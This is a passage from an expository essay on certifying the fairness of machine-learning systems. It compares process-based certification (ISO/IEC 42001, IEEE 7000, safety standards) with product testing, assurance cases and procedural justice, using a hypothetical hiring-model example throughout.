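| A second, independent review with the same error rates | 680 | 32 | 4.7% |
| A second review that flags exactly the same systems | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| One review, but companies release half the flagged systems anyway | 900 | 140 | 16% |
| One review, but a tenth of the sound systems that pass become seriously faulty in use | 800 | 152 | 19% |

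In the last row, a change of setting has undone nearly all the good the review did.

The second review helps only if it can find faults that the first one missed. If both panels judge a hiring model against the same managers' ratings, neither will notice that the managers underrated women. The second panel can even make matters slightly worse. If it misses the same 80 faulty systems but rejects a different tenth of the sound ones, 728 systems pass and 11% of them are faulty. Backup systems in engineering have the same problem, because they protect people only when the main system and the backup fail independently. Rushby notes in *Scientific Certification* that even software designed in different ways often fails in the same places. A company that pays for a second review should therefore give it different data and different people.

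An approval also means less when faults are common. If half of the 1,000 systems had been faulty at the start, the same single review would have left 31% of the approved ones faulty, compared with about 2% if only 5% had been faulty at the start.

Reviewers' real error rates are rarely available, because measuring them requires knowing which systems were faulty, including those that reviewers approved. Researchers can instead plant faults and count how many people find. In the model-card experiment by Bhat and colleagues, participants corrected 40% of the planted errors. Those errors were in a document, and participants had little time, so the figure doesn't establish how many faults an ethics review would catch. But it gives no reason to assume that a typical review catches nearly all of them.

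### The same dispute in safety engineering

Engineers argued about process and product long before anyone tried to certify fairness. Unlike metal parts, which corrode and wear out at rates engineers can measure, software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification or design. The mistake can stay hidden until an unusual input exposes it.

Regulators may still want a failure rate for the whole system, including its software. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains that the target for the most critical aircraft software corresponds to one failure in a billion flying hours. Testing before release can generally demonstrate only about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The paper cites an estimate that demonstrating the aviation target by testing would take 114,155 years.

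Standards for aircraft and industrial software therefore focused on the development process. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more rigorous the process must be, and the more of the checking must come from people independent of the designers. The aviation standard that Habli and colleagues discuss states that reaching one of its levels does not imply any particular failure rate.

Habli and colleagues think this leaves a "large inductive gap", since good methods and tools don't necessarily produce software that fails rarely enough. They cite an earlier assessment by John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes led to lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. Parnas (2011) similarly says that people can certify that a review was done correctly, but not that it found every error.

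An alternative is to certify the product itself. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford give the example of a baby walker. Certifiers perform precisely defined tests on the walker and measure the results. They argue that reliable software needs the same kind of certification, with tests designed for the type of product.

Testing the product works less well when the group at risk is small. Suppose the hiring company wants to be 95% confident that its video software cuts off fewer than 1% of applicants who stammer before they finish an answer. It would have to test about 300 of them with no failures, because a system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If one applicant in 100 stammers, the company would need about 30,000 applicants to find that many. It could recruit volunteers instead, but it would then have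 to do the same for every other group the software might treat badly. A company that can't afford this has to rely partly on process, for instance by asking people who stammer what is likely to go wrong.

Habli and colleagues also keep process evidence, but they use it more narrowly, to show why anyone should trust the tests. The company first argues directly from how the product behaves. It then uses its records to show that the testers were independent of the designers, that the tests covered every requirement, and that they were run on the final version. At the hiring company, the evidence about the model is its shortlisting ratio of 0.80. A record showing that someone outside the team chose the 400 test applicants before seeing any scores is a reason to trust the test that produced that ratio. Without that record, the team might have tried several groups of applicants and reported the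 best result.

This seems the right division of labour, and Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, also considers it sensible to draw on both standards and arguments about the particular system. Standards preserve what an industry has learned from past failures, but Rushby (2006) points out in *VSR & Certification* that they work less well when the problems or methods are new. This is a handicap in machine learning, where methods can change faster than a committee can revise a standard.

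### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must set policies, make people responsible for them, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, choose safeguards, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks these arrangements.

A certificate for a management standard applies to how a company is managed, not to whether its model for screening job applicants is fair. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one certified employer could accept a ratio of 0.70 between two groups' shortlisting rates while another insisted on 0.90. These certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, so a company that retrained its model every week would produce more than 150 versions under one certificate.

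IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by a professional body for engineers, applies more directly to the system itself, setting out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. The team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that it can trace through the design. If the hiring team translated "fairness" into a ratio of at least 0.80, an assessor could check where that requirement came from and how the design dealt with it, but conforming to the standard would not show that 0.80 was a fair limit.

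Both standards still have some value. A company with a procedure for assessing harm will probably find more problems than one without, and an outside audit is better than self-inspection alone. The mistake is to treat the certificate as proof that the product is good. *Certification and Assurance Cases*, a set of slides, gives an older example from ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. It describes as specious the argument that a company must make quality products because it holds the certificate. Arguing that a company's hiring model is fair because the company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has the same flaw.

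Who relies on the certificate also matters. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* describe process arguments as arguments by "delegation", acceptable for consumers but not for producers. A small employer buying a screening model may have no better evidence than the vendor's certificate, but the vendor has the model and can test it.

### How an assurance case joins the two kinds of evidence

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The British offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases for safety after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often require them.

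Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, extend the method to ethical claims. They complain that datasheets, model cards, bias tests and similar tools add up to a disorganised toolbox with no common purpose. In an assurance case, each document either supports a particular claim or has no place. Burr and Leslie describe a six-step method from safety engineering:

1. State the claim.
2. Define its terms and setting.
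3. Choose a line of argument.
4. State what that argument takes for granted.
5. Break the argument into smaller claims.
6. Find evidence for each one.

The hiring company might claim that when recruiters use version 4 of the model to fill sales jobs, applicants who would meet the sales target are equally likely to get an interview whether or not they have taken a career break of over a year. The company knows from the test in its model card that the model's ranking alone fails this standard, so it decides to hide the score for anyone with such a break and have a recruiter read every one of their applications. Its argument could look like this, using evidence invented for this example.

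| Step in the argument | Evidence about the system in use | Evidence about the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software recognises long career breaks | It found 97 of 100 in a set of test applications | Somebody outside the team chose the applications |
| 2. Recruiters read those applications without seeing a score | Access records show that recruiters opened all 97, with no score displayed | The company repeats the test before every release |
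| 3. Recruiters judge those applicants as fairly as they judge others (**weakest step**) | None | All 14 recruiters attended a training session |
| 4. Steps 1 to 3 will stay true | Monthly counts of hidden scores and unread applications | Any change to the model, application form or cut-off reopens the case |

Step 3 is the weakest because the company knows only that recruiters attended training. They may still penalize career breaks as much as the model did. They will also soon learn that a blank score means a career break, which draws their attention to it. The company could test for this by giving recruiters pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break. Until it does, the evidence supports only the claim that recruiters usually read these applications without seeing a score.

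The whole argument fails if any step does. If a reader treats the steps as independent and is 90% confident in each of steps 1, 2 and 4 but 50% confident in step 3, her confidence in the conclusion should be only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36%. In practice the percentages would be guesses, but the calculation shows how a conclusion can be weak despite plenty of good evidence.

A company that writes its own case can still choose a convenient claim or leave out an awkward result. Burr and Leslie want stakeholders and outsiders to examine the evidence and assumptions, and they treat every conclusion as open to revision. The format makes this examination easier, because an applicant who has had a career break can ask why there is no evidence beside step 3 without knowing anything about machine learning.

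### Arguing that a system is acceptable overall

The case about career breaks covers one kind of unfairness. A company could prove that case's claim and still run a system that leaks applicants' recordings or scores them on something irrelevant. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, offer a template for a much broader claim, that using a system for its intended purpose in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. By this they mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. A poll would not show this, because people can object for bad reasons or fail to object when they have good ones.

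The template borrows four principles from medical ethics. The developers first list who benefits from the system, then who faces a remaining risk of harm, then whose control over their own lives it limits. The fourth principle, justice, concerns whether these benefits, risks and limits are distributed fairly. A supporting principle, transparency, requires giving readers enough information to judge the rest. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service, but it adapts easily to hiring.

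| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | Lower recruitment costs | Misses some good staff | Very little |
| Recruiters | Fewer applications to read | Blame for the model's mistakes | Pressure to follow the score |
| Shortlisted applicants | A faster answer | Very little | Must accept scoring in order to apply |
| Good applicants the model rejects | A faster answer, but the wrong one | A lost chance at a job | Must accept scoring, and can't challenge it |

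The people in the last row of the table bear most of the harm and get almost nothing in return, so they have a fairly strong reason to object even if an assessment of the average effect finds that the system did more good than harm. The company could weaken that reason by letting rejected applicants ask a person to read their applications.

Porter and colleagues call their principles a promising contribution, neither sufficient for an ethical outcome nor the only way to reach one, and they leave trials on real systems for later work. Engineers can test how many good applicants the model rejects, but the hardest part of the argument, and the one they are least prepared for, is judging whether those applicants' objection is reasonable, which a test can't measure.

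### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, since people can endorse it and still disagree about what it requires. He thinks people should expect and even welcome such disagreements, and he doesn't see their persistence as a failure of ethics. They do create a difficulty for an assurance case, because fairness measures can conflict and no further testing will show which one "fair" means.

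LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way to score a system's performance on it, so it needs correct answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, or young or old people. A developer could score a car's software by how often it agreed with the majority.

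But the game only records what people say they would choose. Some of its questions involved a person's social status. If most players had preferred to save rich people, software that did the same would have scored well without being any more ethical.

An ethics benchmark would need answers that are correct regardless of what people think, and philosophers disagree about whether such answers exist. Some hold that moral claims state facts, others that they express attitudes and so can't be true or false, and others that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't settle this dispute, but they object that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark has assumed an answer to it. They add that even if moral facts exist, a system in use will encounter situations that no test included, and the rare ones may lead to the most harm.

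These arguments are convincing against a score meant to certify a system as ethical in general, but less so against more modest tests. Car makers can't test brakes in every situation either, but they learn a great deal by testing them. The hiring company doesn't need a theory of moral truth to find out whether its model stays within a limit it has agreed on with applicants. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this makes developers say which values a system reflects and whose they are. Developers could record both in a model card.

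People may argue for years about whether a shortlisting ratio should be at least 0.80 or 0.90, but hardly anyone would defend a model that rejected every applicant who stammered. Tests can therefore show that a system is unacceptable more easily than that it is ethical.

Even a complete description of the model would not be enough, because the harm also depends on how people use it, which is why Porter and colleagues make their main claim about use. People can misuse a well-designed system, and using a system well doesn't excuse developing it unethically. The number of users matters too. If one employer in a city uses the screening model, an applicant it scores badly can apply elsewhere. If every employer buys the same model, she may be unable to get an interview anywhere. The model itself would be unchanged, and no review at a single company would detect the problem.

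### When a fair procedure is enough

The discussion so far has treated process as a way to find out whether a system is ethical, but there is a strong argument that this underrates process. If people can't agree on the right answer, a fair way of deciding may be the best anyone can offer, and it may be what makes the decision acceptable.

The reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between imperfect and pure procedural justice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, as *Rawls on procedures* explains. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice applies when there is no separate right answer, as in a lottery, where any result is fair if the draw was fair.

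Whether a screening model wrongly rejects people with career breaks has a correct answer, but a careful review can still get it wrong, just as a trial can. In the earlier example, 80 of the 800 approvals were wrong. By contrast, if the company has 50 equally strong applicants and time for only 20 interviews, it could draw lots, and no other 20 names would have been a fairer result.

Most ethical choices in machine learning are somewhere between these examples. Setting a limit on the gap between men and women isn't a matter of simply discovering a fact, but it isn't like tossing a coin either. Health services face similar choices when they can't afford every treatment. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed an approach for them called accountability for reasonableness, and Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that people can agree on a fair process more easily than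 on principles. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* lists the four conditions such a process has to meet. At the hiring company they would mean roughly this:

- Publicity: the company publishes its limit and the reasons for it.
- Relevance: fair-minded people, including applicants, could accept those reasons as relevant. "A higher limit would leave us too few interviews for qualified people" might count. "We have a two-year contract for the software" probably wouldn't.
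- Appeals: applicants can challenge the limit, and the company will revise it if they make a good case.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the company meets the first three conditions.

If the company did all this, an applicant who would have preferred a stricter limit might still accept the company's right to choose this one. That acceptance would be an ethical achievement that no test of the model could have produced. But the company would fail the last condition as long as its managers could ignore an appeal without consequences.

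Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, accept that a fair procedure can make decisions about healthcare more legitimate, but doubt that it is enough to justify them morally. In a coin toss, neither outcome is better than the other, whereas some ways of sharing out treatment are better than others. People also have to decide which reasons count as relevant, which reopens the original moral disagreement. And public support doesn't guarantee that a decision is right, since a racist society might support allocating care by race.

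Perhaps the best compromise is what Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, calls "constrained pure procedural justice". Rid uses the phrase to describe how Daniels and Sabin's approach can produce fair decisions, although she thinks its conditions need more detail. In hiring, this would mean ruling out some outcomes from the start and letting a fair procedure choose among the rest. Applicants and the company could settle on a ratio of 0.80 or 0.90, but they couldn't legitimately agree to reject everyone who stammers, even if every other applicant voted for it.

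The value of a fair procedure therefore depends on the property in question.

| Property | Can a fair procedure establish it? |
|---|---|
| Applicants agreed to the recording of their interviews | Yes, if they understood the request and could refuse. Consent is itself a fact about the process |
| Rejected applicants can appeal to a person | Mostly. The company must also show that appeals sometimes succeed |
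| The choice between two defensible fairness measures is legitimate | Yes, if the four conditions hold |
| The limit for the chosen measure is legitimate | Yes, within a range that affected people could reasonably accept |
| The model stays within that limit | No. Somebody has to measure it |
| The software is safe, or keeps recordings private | No. A careful team can still miss a flaw |
| The system respects basic rights | No. A vote can't make it acceptable to exclude disabled people |

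Charlton and DiStefano suggest a further check for decisions in the middle of this table. An organisation can compare its rules with one another and with its past decisions, looking for conflicts it can't explain. They treat a lasting conflict as a warning that something is wrong, though it doesn't show what. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because an organisation's rules and decisions can be consistent and still be wrong.

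The hiring company would fail. According to its consultation log, it stopped scoring applicants' pace and pauses because it had no evidence that they predicted good work. It kept scoring other features of their speech because of a software contract. If a lack of evidence was enough reason to stop in the first case, the company should explain why it wasn't in the second. An auditor could find this conflict by reading two lines of the log, without testing the model or settling what fairness means.

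The auditor would still need the model's results to check whether the company had kept to its limit. If applicants and the company had agreed on a ratio of at least 0.80 through a fair procedure, the company could cite that agreement to defend the figure to someone who wanted 0.90. It could not use the agreement to defend an actual ratio of 0.65 among this year's applicants.
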